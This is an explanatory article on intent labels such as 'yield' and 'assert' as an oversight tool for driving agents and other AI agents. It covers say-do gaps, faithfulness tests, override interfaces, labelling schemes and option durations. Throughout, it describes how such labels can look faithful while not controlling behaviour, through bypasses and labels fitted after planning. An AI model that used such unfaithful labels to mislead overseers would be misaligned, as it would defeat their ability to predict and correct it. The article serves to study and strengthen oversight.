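# Discrete intent labels as a way to oversee what agents do

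## What an intent label is and what an overseer wants from it

An intent label is a word or short phrase that describes an agent's next move, typically something like "yield", "assert", "stop" or "keep speed". The agent, which may be a self-driving car, a robot or a language model working through a task, picks the label from a fixed, human-readable list and outputs it before acting. Designers add labels because the rest of a modern agent is hard to inspect. For example, a neural network turns camera images into steering through millions of numbers, almost none of which has a name. An overseer (any person or program that checks the agent) can read the label before the action and compare the two afterwards.

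Suppose a self-driving car is about to turn left at a junction. An oncoming van is sixty meters away, and a pedestrian is stepping onto the crosswalk of the street the car will enter. The van and the pedestrian are the car's counterparties, the parties toward which it must take a position. Before it plans a path, the car has to output "assert toward the van, yield to the pedestrian". Asserting means going first, and yielding means letting the counterparty go first. So the car should cross the van's lane ahead of the van, then wait before the crosswalk until the pedestrian has crossed.

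### From observation to motion

The chain begins with an observation, which consists of camera images and the car's own recent speed and position. The decider, the part of the agent that chooses the label, uses this observation to pick "assert" for the van and "yield" for the pedestrian. The executor then turns the labels into a plan, a list of positions for the car at fixed moments over the next few seconds. This step is needed because a label alone is too coarse to steer by. *ReAL-AD* (2025), a driving system built around a language model, makes this point about the phrase "yield to approaching vehicles", which contains no speed or direction. Motors and brakes carry out the start of the plan, then the car observes the scene again and the chain repeats. The executed motion therefore consists of the starts of many plans, and it need not match any one of them from end to end.

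Much current work on this chain uses vision-language-action (VLA) models, networks that take images and text and output both language and motion. For example, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes in camera images and the car's recent movement, writes out its reasoning as text, and then outputs a path of 64 points, one for every tenth of a second. *DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reasoning text with a short label. Its notation for the chain is x → m → τ, where x is the driving input, m is the label and τ is the path. The driving literature calls m a meta-action, a coarse label for the vehicle's own upcoming motion, such as "decelerate" or "turn left". Engineers usually train these models to imitate recorded driving first. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions, receives a numerical score for each result and shifts toward actions that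 score well.

The executor normally receives the scene as well as the label, because it needs details that a label like "yield to the pedestrian" leaves out, such as where the curb is. A bypass is any route by which information reaches the executor without passing through the label. A bypass is not a fault in itself, but it means the executor could choose a motion without using the label.

An overseer can read the decider's label, block it or replace it before the executor acts on it. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) describes a driving model that allows both blocking and replacing. Its decider chooses among "stop", "slow", "keep" and "accelerate" and adds a target value, such as the distance within which to stop. Facts from the car's perception can block a choice. For example, a red light for the car's lane rules out "keep" and "accelerate". A hand-written rule can also issue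 "stop" in place of the decider, and the same executor carries it out without retraining. At the junction, one rule might block "assert" toward anyone on a crosswalk, and another might replace "assert toward the van" with "yield" when the van is coming too fast.

A human overseer needs to see what the system intends to do and be able to change it. The open-source driving system Autoware has designs for both. Autoware's *Planning factors* defines a fixed list of behavior types, such as "crosswalk", "stop-sign" and "merge", which applications can show to operators and passengers. Autoware's *Cooperation* describes a way to override single decisions. Each situation that calls for a decision becomes a scene with its own ID, which the operator uses to change the decision for that scene alone. A remote operator could then make the car wait for the van while the software goes on driving. Autoware's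 *Vehicle operation* contrasts this with a request to intervene, which obliges the operator to switch to manual driving. Autoware has not yet released the public interface for overriding single decisions. An override also doesn't always make the car more careful. An older Autoware page describes an operator forcing a lane change that the software had declined because of an obstacle.

### Reading the label back from the motion

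An overseer needs a read-back rule to compare a stated label with a path. This rule assigns a label to a planned or executed action, and because it is fixed, two auditors with the same path will always get the same label. Zhang and colleagues use a rule based on the car's speed three seconds ahead. If that speed is below 0.5 meters per second, the label is "stop". Otherwise, the label is "slow" if the speed has dropped by more than 1 meter per second from the present speed, "accelerate" if it has risen by more than 1, and "keep" in all other cases.

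That rule needs only the car's own path. "Assert toward the van" is about which vehicle goes first, so its read-back rule also needs the van's path. A simple version finds the patch of road where the two paths cross and checks which vehicle enters it first. It uses a forecast of the van's path to judge a plan and the recorded path to judge what happened. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026), a study of monitors for driving models, makes the general point that a list of the car's future positions doesn't include the lanes or other road users that a stated maneuver refers to, so a checker has to get these from somewhere else.

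With a read-back rule in hand, disagreement becomes a number. The say-do gap is the share of decisions in which the stated label differs from the label read back from the agent's own plan:

say-do gap = (1/N) × Σ [Φ(aₜ) ≠ dₜ]

Here dₜ is the label at decision t, aₜ is the plan made then, Φ is the read-back rule, and N is the number of decisions. The bracket is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. The say-exec gap is the same share, computed with the executed motion instead of the plan.

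Suppose the car makes twelve decisions during the turn, and we look only at the label toward the pedestrian. The first eight are "yield". Then the pedestrian stops and waves the car through, and the last four are "assert". Eleven of the twelve plans match their labels. In one early case the label is "yield" but the plan takes the car over the crosswalk ahead of the pedestrian, so the say-do gap is 1/12, or about 8%. In the end the car does go first, so all eight "yield" labels differ from the executed motion and the say-exec gap is 8/12, or 67%. Yet seven of those eight labels matched the plan at the time, and the decider dropped "yield" for a good reason. A large say-exec gap can come from plans that the car fails to carry out or from frequent changes of decision, and an overseer can't tell which from the number alone.

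### What a label gives up against free text

Many driving models output sentences rather than labels. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, give the example "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down". They point out that this sentence claims both that the stated reason contributes to the maneuver and that the pedestrian is a real cause of the slowing. The label "yield to the pedestrian" claims only that the car will perform the maneuver.

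Because a label makes fewer claims, a program can check it without interpreting it. Yu and colleagues note that "move over", "merge right" and "position for the upcoming turn" may all describe the same maneuver. Their simplest monitor needs a dictionary of 200 phrases to turn sentences into labels before it can make any comparison. Some sentences contain no decision to extract. *Alpamayo-R1* criticizes earlier training texts for advice that the car should "be cautious", which is compatible with almost any path. An overseer can also count labels to find out how often a fleet asserted toward pedestrians last month, and whether it did so more often after dark.

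A bare intent label doesn't give the reason for a maneuver. "Yield to the pedestrian" is the same output whether somebody is on the crosswalk or the perception system has misclassified a signpost as a person. Yu and colleagues accept a written rationale as a standard for judging the car only if its facts are true of the scene, its maneuver is safe, and the facts justify the maneuver. With a bare label, an overseer can check only whether the maneuver is safe. A list of labels can include some coarse reasons, such as Autoware's "crosswalk" or "stop-sign" for a halt, but only reasons that its designers thought of in advance.

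How much this loss matters depends on how good the written reasons were. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. A fluent sentence about a pedestrian can be plausible without reflecting what caused the braking, and so can a label.

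### Three ways for label and action to agree

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), when two events are correlated, either one causes the other or an earlier factor causes both. So if the car's labels and plans always agree, the plan may follow from the label, the label may be chosen to fit a motion already planned, or both may follow from the scene.

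A designer could produce a fitted label on purpose by running the planner first, applying the read-back rule to the plan and displaying the result. The say-do gap would be zero, but editing the displayed label would not change what the car does. A fitted label can also arise unintentionally. A network may output the label before the path even though the internal state behind the label already contained the motion, so the order of the outputs is little evidence that the label isn't fitted. A fitted label can still serve as a warning, since an overseer who reads "assert toward the pedestrian" can brake.

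The encyclopedia's example of a common cause is falling air pressure, which causes both a drop in a barometer's mercury and a storm. Breaking the barometer does not change the chance of a storm. Similarly, the sight of the pedestrian may cause the car to produce the word "yield" and, separately, to brake. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a test of driving models, calls this producing language "in parallel with" the path instead of "upstream of" it. In that case, the label adds nothing for an observer who already knows everything relevant in the scene, but it may add a good deal for a remote operator with a poor video link.

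Ordinary training can easily produce the common-cause arrangement. Each scene in recorded driving has one path and one label, so the scene determines both. An executor that sees the pedestrian through a bypass can learn to brake in response to the pedestrian alone. Zhang and colleagues prove that for every planner that uses the label, another ignores it and imitates the recorded driver equally well, so both get the same training score.

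An overseer can change what an agent does by changing its label only when the plan follows from the label. In the other two arrangements, the car still turns in front of the van after someone replaces "assert toward the van" with "yield toward the van".

### Four demands on a label

An overseer wants a label to predict the agent's action, cause it, and cover what matters. The overseer also wants the agent to use the label in the same sense as the reader understands it. A label can meet some of these requirements but not others.

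A label is predictively faithful if knowing it helps an observer forecast the action. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) scores the explanations that language models give of their own answers in this way. A second model predicts how the first will answer a slightly altered question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the gain in accuracy divided by the largest gain possible. For the car, an observer might correctly guess who goes first at 80 out of 100 crosswalks without the label and at 95 with it. The gain is 15 out of a possible 20, so the score is 0.75.

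Suppose the car outputs "yield to the pedestrian" at every crosswalk, but its plans let the pedestrian go first at only 80 in 100. The say-do gap is only 20%, but because the label never varies, an observer can't use it to tell at which crosswalks the car plans to yield. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues divide the gap by the one that two unrelated outputs with the same frequencies would show. Here that is also 20%, so the ratio is 1, which means the label agrees with the plan no better than chance.

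Causal faithfulness means that changing the label, with all else fixed, changes the action to match. Researchers test for it by forcing the label and planning again. Suppose the car's label toward the van has matched its plan on every turn for a year. The car still fails the test if an operator switches the label from "assert" to "yield" and the planned path stays the same. Even a label that completely controls every plan may be a poor guide to which vehicle goes first, because the next label may reverse it half a second later.

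Coverage can fail even when the car honors both labels. The car crosses ahead of the van and stops for the pedestrian, but there is too little room before the crosswalk, so its rear half is left in the van's lane. Neither label specified where to wait. Every list of labels leaves things out. The four decisions in *Commit2Drive*, for example, concern only speed. *AutoVLA-D* (2026), another driving model, must pick exactly one label from a list that includes "yield" and "left_turn" as alternatives. The car at the junction is doing both, and "yield" in that list does not specify to whom. The car stopped across the van's lane is a good reason to judge a path's safety separately from its agreement with the stated maneuver, as Yu and colleagues do.

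Of the things an overseer wants from a label, the hardest for a program to check is that it means what people take it to mean. Zhang and colleagues count both "stop" and "slow" as "yield" when they score yielding. Under that coding, a car that slows from 8 to 6 meters per second and drives over the crosswalk in front of a pedestrian has yielded. Its plan reads back as "yield", so the say-do gap is zero, and forcing the label to "accelerate" might well make the car speed up. But the pedestrian, who took "yield" to mean that the car would let people cross, has to jump back.

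## Defining labels such as yield and assert toward each other party

A program can check "yield to the pedestrian" only if somebody has defined yielding in terms of motion, and engineers need that definition even earlier, to train the decider. Traffic recordings contain the path of every vehicle but not the driver's intention, so researchers compute labels from the paths and train models to predict those labels. Most of the definitions come from trajectory prediction, in which a model forecasts the movements of all nearby road users and often of the self-driving car itself, called the ego vehicle. "The ego vehicle yields to the van" describes the same motion whether it is a forecast or a commitment, so the definitions also apply to agents that state their intentions.

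### Comparing arrival times

The simplest definition depends on which of two vehicles first reaches the point where their paths cross. Kumar, Gu and colleagues (2020) used this definition in *Interaction-Based Trajectory Prediction Over a Hybrid Traffic Graph* to train a forecasting model at Uber's self-driving division. Their program compares the paths that each ordered pair of vehicles later drove. If the paths don't cross, the label is "ignoring". If they do, the vehicle that reaches the crossing point first is "going" and the other is "yielding".

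Every crossing produces one "going" and one "yielding", so the two labels are equally common. Each makes up 4.5% of the pairs in Uber's data, and "ignoring" makes up the other 91%. A model could be right 91% of the time by always predicting "ignoring", but it would be useless at a junction. To discourage this, Kumar and colleagues weighted errors on the two rare labels about 24 times as heavily as errors on "ignoring".

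The rule works only between parties that move. Signs and traffic lights never arrive at a crossing point, so the program computes no labels of this kind toward them.

### Measuring how the line between two cars turns

Chen, Tonkens and Pavone (2023), in *Categorical Traffic Transformer*, use a rule that doesn't need a crossing point. Draw an arrow from one road user to the other and follow its bearing, θ, as both of them move. The rule adds up the changes in bearing over a fixed time window:

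Δθ = Σ (θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ)

The pair's class is "counterclockwise" if the total is above a fixed threshold, "clockwise" if it is below minus the threshold, and "static" otherwise. For example, a pair is static when one car follows another down a straight road and the arrow keeps pointing the same way.

Suppose the ego car drives north from (0, −10) to (0, 10), and another car drives east from (−10, 0) to (10, 0). The arrow runs from the other car to the ego car, and its bearing is the angle from due east, with counterclockwise turns positive. The table shows the two possible outcomes.

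| Moment | Ego goes first: ego / other | Bearing | Ego yields: ego / other | Bearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, −10) / (−10, 0) | −45° | (0, −10) / (−10, 0) | −45° |
| 2 | (0, 0) / (−5, 0) | 0° | (0, −5) / (0, 0) | −90° |
| 3 | (0, 5) / (0, 0) | 90° | (0, 0) / (5, 0) | −180° |
| 4 | (0, 10) / (10, 0) | 135° | (0, 10) / (10, 0) | −225° |

The arrow turns +180° if the ego car goes first and −180° if it yields. It ends up pointing the same way in both cases, since −225° and 135° are the same bearing. A program therefore can't distinguish the two by comparing only the first and last directions. It has to add up the successive turns, measuring each the short way round. The formula that Chen and colleagues print uses the arctangent of a ratio, which gives the same value for an arrow and its opposite, so a working version needs the two-argument arctangent.

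The ego car has to choose between these two outcomes, which is a good reason to use a discrete label here. If someone gradually delays the ego car until the first case becomes the second, at some point both cars reach (0, 0) at the same moment and collide. Paths that can change smoothly into one another without such a collision belong to the same homotopy class, so these two belong to different classes.

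In practice, time windows often end before both cars have crossed. If the ego car is still waiting at (0, −10) when the other car reaches (10, 0), the arrow has turned only −90°. Whether the pair counts as "clockwise" or "static" then depends on the threshold.

### Why the geometric class is not yet "yield"

Now the other car comes from the east, driving from (10, 0) to (−10, 0). If the ego car goes first, the arrow turns from −135° through −180° to −315°, a total of −180°. If the ego car yields, the total is +180°. These signs are the opposite of those for a car from the west, so "counterclockwise" means that the ego car goes first when crossing traffic comes from the left, but that it yields when the traffic comes from the right. In Chen and colleagues' example of a merging ambulance, "counterclockwise" means yielding to the ambulance.

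The class can also be "clockwise" or "counterclockwise" when nobody has to give way. For example, two cars approach each other on a two-way street with right-hand traffic, 40 meters apart and offset sideways by 3.5 meters. By the time they pass each other and are 40 meters apart again, the arrow has turned about 170° counterclockwise, though neither car yielded. So a program that translates the class into "yield" or "assert" must also establish that the paths conflict and which side the other party comes from.

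Even a correct translation gives only the order in which the two parties went. A car that stalls just before the junction is labelled "yield" because the other car goes first, and so is a car whose driver is looking at a phone. The order also can't show that two intentions clashed. If two drivers both intend to yield, they may wait until one gives up and goes, and the recording then contains one "yield" and one "assert". If both had intended to assert, a program working from the finished paths would still find that one of them arrived first, or that they crashed.

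When a car learns its labels from recordings, its decider learns to predict who will go first. An overseer who reads "yield to the van" probably expects the car to wait even if the van hesitates, but the decider can't learn that from the arrival order.

### Sixty million joint labels for five road users

The *Categorical Traffic Transformer* labels the whole scene at once. Besides a class for every pair, it predicts the lane in which each road user will end up. With N road users and M lanes, the number of joint labels is

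Mᴺ × 3^(N(N−1)/2)

The exponent N(N−1)/2 is the number of pairs of road users. Each pair needs only one class, because reversing the arrow changes its direction but not how far it turns. For five road users and four lanes, the count is 4⁵ × 3¹⁰ = 1,024 × 59,049 = 60,466,176. A sixth road user raises it to about 59 billion.

Someone who oversees only the ego car has far fewer label combinations to consider, with 3⁴ = 81 for four other parties and 243 for five. The larger count across all parties still matters for the model, because whether the ego car should assert toward a van may depend on whether the van is about to stop for a cyclist.

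To avoid listing all the combinations, the model first estimates a separate probability for every lane label and every pair label, which makes 15 choices in the five-party scene. It then ranks the choices, giving higher ranks to those near the self-driving car and those in which no single outcome dominates. The model sets every low-ranked choice to its most likely value and combines the alternatives for the rest, keeping the most probable combinations. For example, three open pair labels give 27 combinations.

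Multiplying separate probabilities ignores the way that one choice depends on another. To correct for this, a further part of the network gives each sampled combination a score, g, as a whole. Training raises the score of the combination that really occurred relative to the others:

loss = −log [ exp g(actual) / Σ exp g(sampled) ]

The shortcut can hide possibilities from an overseer. If the model assigns near-certain probability to the cyclist waiting and so fixes that choice, none of the combinations it offers will have the cyclist going first, no matter how dangerous that would be.

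### Training the motion to follow labels that never happened

A model that merely imitates recordings can learn to ignore its labels. Chen and colleagues counter this by also giving their decoder, which plays the part of an executor, labels that did not occur. It has no recorded path to imitate for these, so they penalize any path that falls outside the requested class:

penalty = max(0, −margin)

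The margin is positive when the path belongs to the class and negative otherwise. Suppose the threshold is 30°, the requested class is "clockwise", and the margin is the distance to the threshold in degrees. If the arrow turns −50°, the path is 20° inside the class and the penalty is zero. If it turns +10°, the path is 40° outside, and training pushes it toward a clockwise turn. A similar penalty applies to lanes.

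The trained decoder mostly follows the pair labels it receives. On nuScenes, a set of recordings from Boston and Singapore, 92.88% of its three-second forecasts fell into the requested class. On the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, 85.99% of its eight-second forecasts did. The say-do gaps are therefore about 7% and 14%. These are averages over pairs, and many pairs in traffic hardly interact, so the gap may well be larger at contested crossings.

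A decoder that follows labels also follows bad ones. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a parked car suddenly pulls into a lane because its label specified that move. The probabilities of the joint labels offer some protection. In the ambulance example, the researchers connected their traffic model to GPT-4, which suggested yielding by moving into the left lane. The traffic model gave that combination a very low probability, and GPT-4 then suggested slowing down in the current lane.

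Kumar and colleagues' model forecast that one car would yield to another at a four-way stop. When they reversed the label by hand, the forecast paths changed so that the second car yielded instead. They illustrate this with a single scene, and another of their results suggests that the forecasts depend only partly on the labels. When they removed label prediction from the model, its average position error rose only from 1.67 to 1.70 meters. The part of the model that computes the paths also exchanges other information between vehicles, so one vehicle can affect another's forecast path without using the labels.

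A model trained on correct labels may still not behave as the labels' names suggest. In *Designing Explainable Autonomous Driving System for Trustworthy Interaction*, Tang (2022) compared two ways of teaching a model relations such as "follow" and "yield". One model received the correct relations during training. The other inferred them with the help of reward functions that defined what following or yielding should achieve. Tang then tested both in an unfamiliar situation, where the lead car started behind the car that was supposed to follow it. Only the model with the reward functions slowed the follower until the lead car had passed.

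Tang also removed the specific reward functions while keeping the inferred relations. In a simulated lane change, the share of correctly identified relations fell from 99.95% to 50%, because the model used one type for every kind of interaction. Yet its error in forward position also fell, from 0.529 to 0.377 meters. An engineer who compared the two models only on forecasting error would therefore choose the one with less meaningful labels.

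### Influencers and reactors

*FJMP* (Rowe, Ethier and colleagues, 2022) uses arrival order to decide whose path to forecast first. It checks whether two vehicles would occupy the same space within a set time of each other. If so, it finds the earliest such conflict and labels the vehicle that gets there first the influencer and the other the reactor. Otherwise, it labels the pair as having no interaction.

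The model draws an arrow from each influencer to its reactor and forecasts the influencer's path first. Each vehicle's forecast depends on past motion, the map, and the forecasts for its influencers. This lets the method handle scenes with up to 50 road users, or 1,225 pairs, by keeping only the strongest interactions.

The ordering fails if the arrows form a circle. For example, car A can cross ahead of car B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, each at a different spot in the same junction. Rowe and colleagues break such circles by deleting the arrow with the lowest predicted probability. This is a reasonable compromise for a forecast, but in a record of an agent's intentions it would erase one of the agent's relations and make the two parties look unrelated.

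The time limit can also erase a relation. Suppose the limit is three seconds. A car that crosses two seconds after a cyclist is a reactor, but a car that waits five seconds is labeled as having no interaction with the cyclist, even though it gave way more generously. The rule also labels any car that closely follows another in the same lane a reactor. Most people wouldn't call that yielding, but the following car meets the rule because it soon occupies the space the lead car has left.

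The names of the labels can also mislead. FJMP extends the approach of M2I, an earlier system for pairs of road users. MIT's *Anticipating others’ behavior on the road* describes M2I as inferring which of the two has the right of way, and calls them the "passer" and the "yielder". Rowe and colleagues describe the same system as choosing the influencer by who reaches the conflict point first. The two descriptions disagree about a car that runs a red light and arrives first without having the right of way. Under the second description, the driver who brakes to avoid it becomes the "yielder". An auditor who used such labels to count how often a fleet asserted would learn little about how well it obeys traffic law.

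"Influencer" also suggests that one party caused the other's behavior, which arrival order can't establish. If a driver stops and waves a pedestrian across, the pedestrian reaches the conflict point first and is labeled the influencer, even though the pedestrian crossed because the driver stopped.

### Tying a decision to a named road user

*DriveFoundry* (Yao, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) presents a scheme from the carmaker Xiaomi that defines decisions by their purpose. The scheme has five lateral decisions, such as "lane change" and "turn", and nine longitudinal ones. "Yield" means giving way to a specific road user. Slowing behind the vehicle ahead is "lead obstacle following", and waiting at a red light is "stop for static constraints". A label that described only the car's own motion, such as "decelerate", would cover all three.

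Software and human annotators first divide a recording into segments and identify the factors that affect what the car does, such as a pedestrian entering its path. They then attach a decision to each factor, record when the connection starts and ends, and note whether the factor motivates the decision or constrains it. A car can have several decisions at once. Yao and colleagues point out that it may turn, yield to one road user and pass before another, as the car turning left between the van and the pedestrian does.

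Defining labels by purpose brings them closer to what people mean by "yield", but it makes them harder to reproduce, because two auditors with the same recording could disagree. In one *DriveFoundry* case, a large truck pauses while blocking a junction. It may be yielding to the ego vehicle, but it could also be completing a tight turn or waiting for someone out of sight. A vision-language model proposes many of the labels, and people correct them. Where annotators can't settle what a vehicle is doing, the scheme masks the label so that the model doesn't train on a guess.

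Predicting these labels is still difficult. On 1,000 hand-labeled moments, Xiaomi's model predicted the correct longitudinal decision 81.5% of the time and the correct lateral decision 72.1%, and it identified the key factors with 75.2% accuracy. Yao and colleagues report these figures separately, so the figures don't show how often the model attached "yield" to the correct road user. If the model outputs "yield" because of the wrong pedestrian, its decision still counts as correct, but the car may drive at the pedestrian it should yield to.

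The same system also uses six meta-actions: "steer left", "steer right", "straight", "accelerate", "decelerate" and "maintain speed". Like the four speed decisions of *Commit2Drive*, they are easy to read from the ego car's path, but they don't name the other party. The left turn at the junction might become "accelerate, steer left, decelerate", and a reader can't tell whether the car slowed for the pedestrian or for the bend.

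One of Xiaomi's test questions shows why a label should identify the other party. A car is yielding to a pedestrian, and the question is whether the car could go once that pedestrian has cleared its path. The model answers that it could not, because another pedestrian is waiting behind the first. If each pedestrian had a separate label, the record would show one "yield" ending while the other continued. The record would not change when the first pedestrian left if it contained only "decelerate" or a "yield" that named no one.

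### Choosing the words

The schemes largely agree on "yield" but not on its opposite.

| Scheme | What carries the label | Labels | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Ordered pair of vehicles | Going, yielding, ignoring | Who reaches the crossing point first |
| Chen and colleagues | Unordered pair of road users | Clockwise, counterclockwise, static | Total turn of the arrow between them |
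| Rowe and colleagues | Pair of road users | Influencer, reactor, no interaction | Who reaches the conflict point first, within a time limit |
| Yao and colleagues: decisions | A factor, often a road user | Yield, proceed with priority and 12 others | Rules, a vision-language model and human review |
| Yao and colleagues: meta-actions | The ego car alone | Accelerate, decelerate, steer left and three others | The ego car's own path |

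A label's name can change even within a single document. *DriveFoundry* lists "proceed with priority" among its decisions, but the corresponding entry in its detailed definitions is "overtaking". That entry describes proceeding with the right of way, which is not what most drivers mean by overtaking. An annotator who saw only the name "overtaking" would label different events from one who read the definition.

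None of these schemes uses "assert", but it is a convenient opposite of "yield" because "pass" also means overtaking, "going" could describe a car on an empty road, and "priority" implies a legal right. However, "assert" suggests pressure on the other party. Here it means only going first, so it also applies to a car that crosses well ahead of a van.

The list also needs a label for parties with which the car has no conflict, like "ignoring" in Uber's scheme. Without one, the car would have to declare "assert" toward every vehicle on the far side of the road, and the few cases that deserve attention would be hard to spot. "Ignoring" is a poor name for this label, because an overseer could take it to mean that the car has detected someone and will not take them into account.

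### Hesitation and parties without a label

Showing only the most likely label can hide how close the probabilities were. In the model of Kumar and colleagues, the part that computes the paths receives the probabilities of all three labels and blends their effects. If "yielding" has a probability of 51% and "going" 49%, the display shows "yielding", but the motion comes from a nearly equal mixture of the two. Human drivers do something similar when they edge forward to find out whether the other car will give way. Tang's model can't represent that kind of negotiation because it assumes that each relation stays the same for the whole forecast and that the parties cooperate. Tang names both assumptions as limits to remove in future work.

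The car also has to detect a party before it can have a label toward it. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the list has no row for that person, and the car may drive toward them even though every label on the list is correct and every plan matches its label. Sometimes the designers leave parties out. Uber's scheme covers only vehicles that aren't parked, so it has no label toward a pedestrian or a parked car that is about to pull out.

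Careful drivers also slow down in case someone is hidden from view, such as a child who could run out from behind a parked van. In *DriveFoundry*, "yield" requires a specific road user, and "speed adaptation" covers poor visibility but excludes blind spots caused by vehicles, so there is no obvious label for slowing beside the van. A plain "slow" label would cover it, and slowing would also protect a pedestrian the car has not detected. An overseer may therefore want both kinds of label, one for the car's own speed and one for each party it has detected.

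### The unequal cost of a wrong label

Accuracy weights all errors equally, but mistaking "not yielding" for "yielding" is much worse than the reverse. *Dynamic Inference* (Xu, 2021) considers a self-driving car that is trying to move into a gap in the neighboring lane and has to predict whether the car behind the gap will yield. Wrongly predicting "not yield" wastes an opportunity to change lanes, while wrongly predicting "yield" may lead to a collision if the other driver speeds up. Xu therefore proposes a small loss for the first error and a large one for the second, especially when the gap is short.

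To see the effect, let a missed chance cost 1 and a dangerous mistake cost 50. If the probability that the other car yields is p, predicting "yield" has an expected cost of 50 × (1 − p), and predicting "not yield" has an expected cost of p. "Yield" is the cheaper prediction only if

p > 50/51 ≈ 98%

If both mistakes were equally bad, a 50% probability of yielding would be enough. In Xu's simple model, this probability rises with the distance between the cars and reaches 50% at a critical distance. If the odds of yielding grow by a factor of about 1.65 with each extra meter, the car should act on "yield" only when the distance exceeds the critical distance by nearly 8 meters.

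When the self-driving car acts on its prediction by turning on its blinker, the other driver may brake or close the gap, so Xu has the model predict again after each response. "Assert toward the van" also depends on a prediction that the van will yield, and the label alone doesn't show how certain that prediction was.

Some mismatches between the car's own labels and its plans are also more dangerous than others. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 decisions toward pedestrians and finds 20 in which the plan contradicts the label, a say-do gap of 2%. If the label was "assert" in all 20 and the car planned to wait, some passengers arrived a few seconds late. If the label was "yield" and the car planned to go first, the overseer saw a label meaning that the pedestrian could cross, while the car planned to drive through the pedestrian's path. The auditor therefore needs to count each kind of mismatch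 separately.

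## How long a label binds: the options framework and language subtasks

Someone who sees that a car intends to yield also needs to know how long that intention will last. During the left turn in the earlier example, the car output "yield to the pedestrian" eight times, then switched to "assert" when the pedestrian waved it through. An auditor could count that as eight short commitments that the car kept, or as one long commitment that it broke off. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) sets out the option, a standard way to describe actions that last over time in reinforcement learning. An option has three parts, and "yield to the pedestrian" can be written as an option.

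| Part | What it fixes | For "yield to the pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|
| Start set | The situations in which the agent may begin the option | The pedestrian is on the crosswalk or about to step onto it, and the car can still stop in time |
| Policy | The probability of each action in each situation while the option runs | Brake to a halt short of the crosswalk, then wait |
| Stopping probability | The chance that the option ends in each situation | 0 while the pedestrian is in the car's path or heading for it, 1 once the pedestrian has cleared it or turned back |

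The decider picks an option whose start set includes the current situation. The option's policy picks an action, the situation changes, and the option either ends there or continues with another action. When it ends, the decider picks again.

The start set prevents the car from choosing a label it couldn't carry out. At 8 meters per second, a car that brakes at 3 meters per second squared needs 8² / (2 × 3) ≈ 10.7 meters to stop. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is 6 meters from the crosswalk, "yield" is no longer available, and the car needs a different label for braking as hard as it can.

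A designer may also want "yield" to expire after ten seconds, in case the pedestrian is just standing and talking to a friend. A basic option can't do this because its stopping probability depends only on the present situation, which doesn't include how long the car has waited. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow options whose policy and stopping rule depend on everything that has happened since the option began.

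### Finishing an option and interrupting it

To choose between options, an agent estimates what each is worth. If option o starts in situation s and lasts k steps, its value is

Q(s, o) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(sₖ) ]

Here r₁ to rₖ are the rewards received while the option runs, and sₖ is the situation in which it ends. The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over the possible outcomes. V(s) is the value of choosing a new option in situation s, which is the average of Q(s, o) over the options, weighted by how likely the decider is to pick each.

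Suppose the car gets a reward of −1 for each step it waits and 10 for a clear road, and γ is 0.9. If the pedestrian will take four steps to cross, "yield" is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 + 0.6561 × 10 ≈ 3.1. Suppose the pedestrian then stops and waves. If the car keeps waiting, the pedestrian may take six more steps to give up and cross, so continuing to yield is worth only about 0.6. Going first takes one step and is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.

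An agent that always finishes its options would wait out the six steps. Sutton and colleagues propose interrupting the option at any step where V(s), the value of choosing again, exceeds Q(s, o), the value of continuing. They prove that an agent with correct values loses nothing on average by doing this, and it often gains.

The proof concerns the agent's own reward. A pedestrian who steps out because the car is displaying "yield" is relying on that option running to its end, but the comparison doesn't include that reliance unless the designer put it into the reward. An overseer therefore has good reason to want the record to show which options finished and which the agent interrupted. For the left turn, the record would contain one "yield" with a start time, an end time and the entry "interrupted", which is easier to review than eight separate labels.

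### What a record of options leaves out

Under the options framework, an overseer can block an option when the agent chooses it, judge the agent's behavior while the option runs, and know what condition should end it. How long an option will run may be hard to predict. If the stopping probability is 0.05 at every step, an option lasts 20 steps on average, but one in twenty will end after the first step.

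The same situation can also lead to different actions under different options. Sutton and colleagues give the example of picking up an object and putting it down, which may require opposite movements from the same arm position. An auditor therefore can't tell from the camera images alone whether the robot acted correctly, and also needs a record of which option was running.

A fixed list of options also limits what the agent can do. In one experiment by Sutton and colleagues, an agent moves through a grid of four rooms using options that lead to the doorways. These options made planning much faster when the goal was a doorway, but no sequence of them could reliably reach a goal in the middle of a room. The researchers solved this by adding the single-step moves (up, down, left and right) to the list. But a car that can choose between "yield" and "turn the wheel by two degrees" can do everything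 by small steps and never output a label that is useful to an overseer.

The framework also doesn't include a name in an option's definition, so options called "yield" and "17" are the same if their three parts are the same. People can name options they write by hand, but naming becomes harder when the agent learns the options.

### Why learned options shrink or take over

Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, let an agent develop its own options. The designer chooses only how many there are. Training then adjusts each option's policy and stopping probability, in small steps, in the direction that increases the expected reward. The policy shifts toward actions that turn out to be worth more. The stopping probability depends on the advantage of staying:

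A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

If the advantage is positive, the current option is worth more than a fresh choice, so training lowers the stopping probability in that situation. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes this as the option getting longer. If the advantage is negative, training raises that probability.

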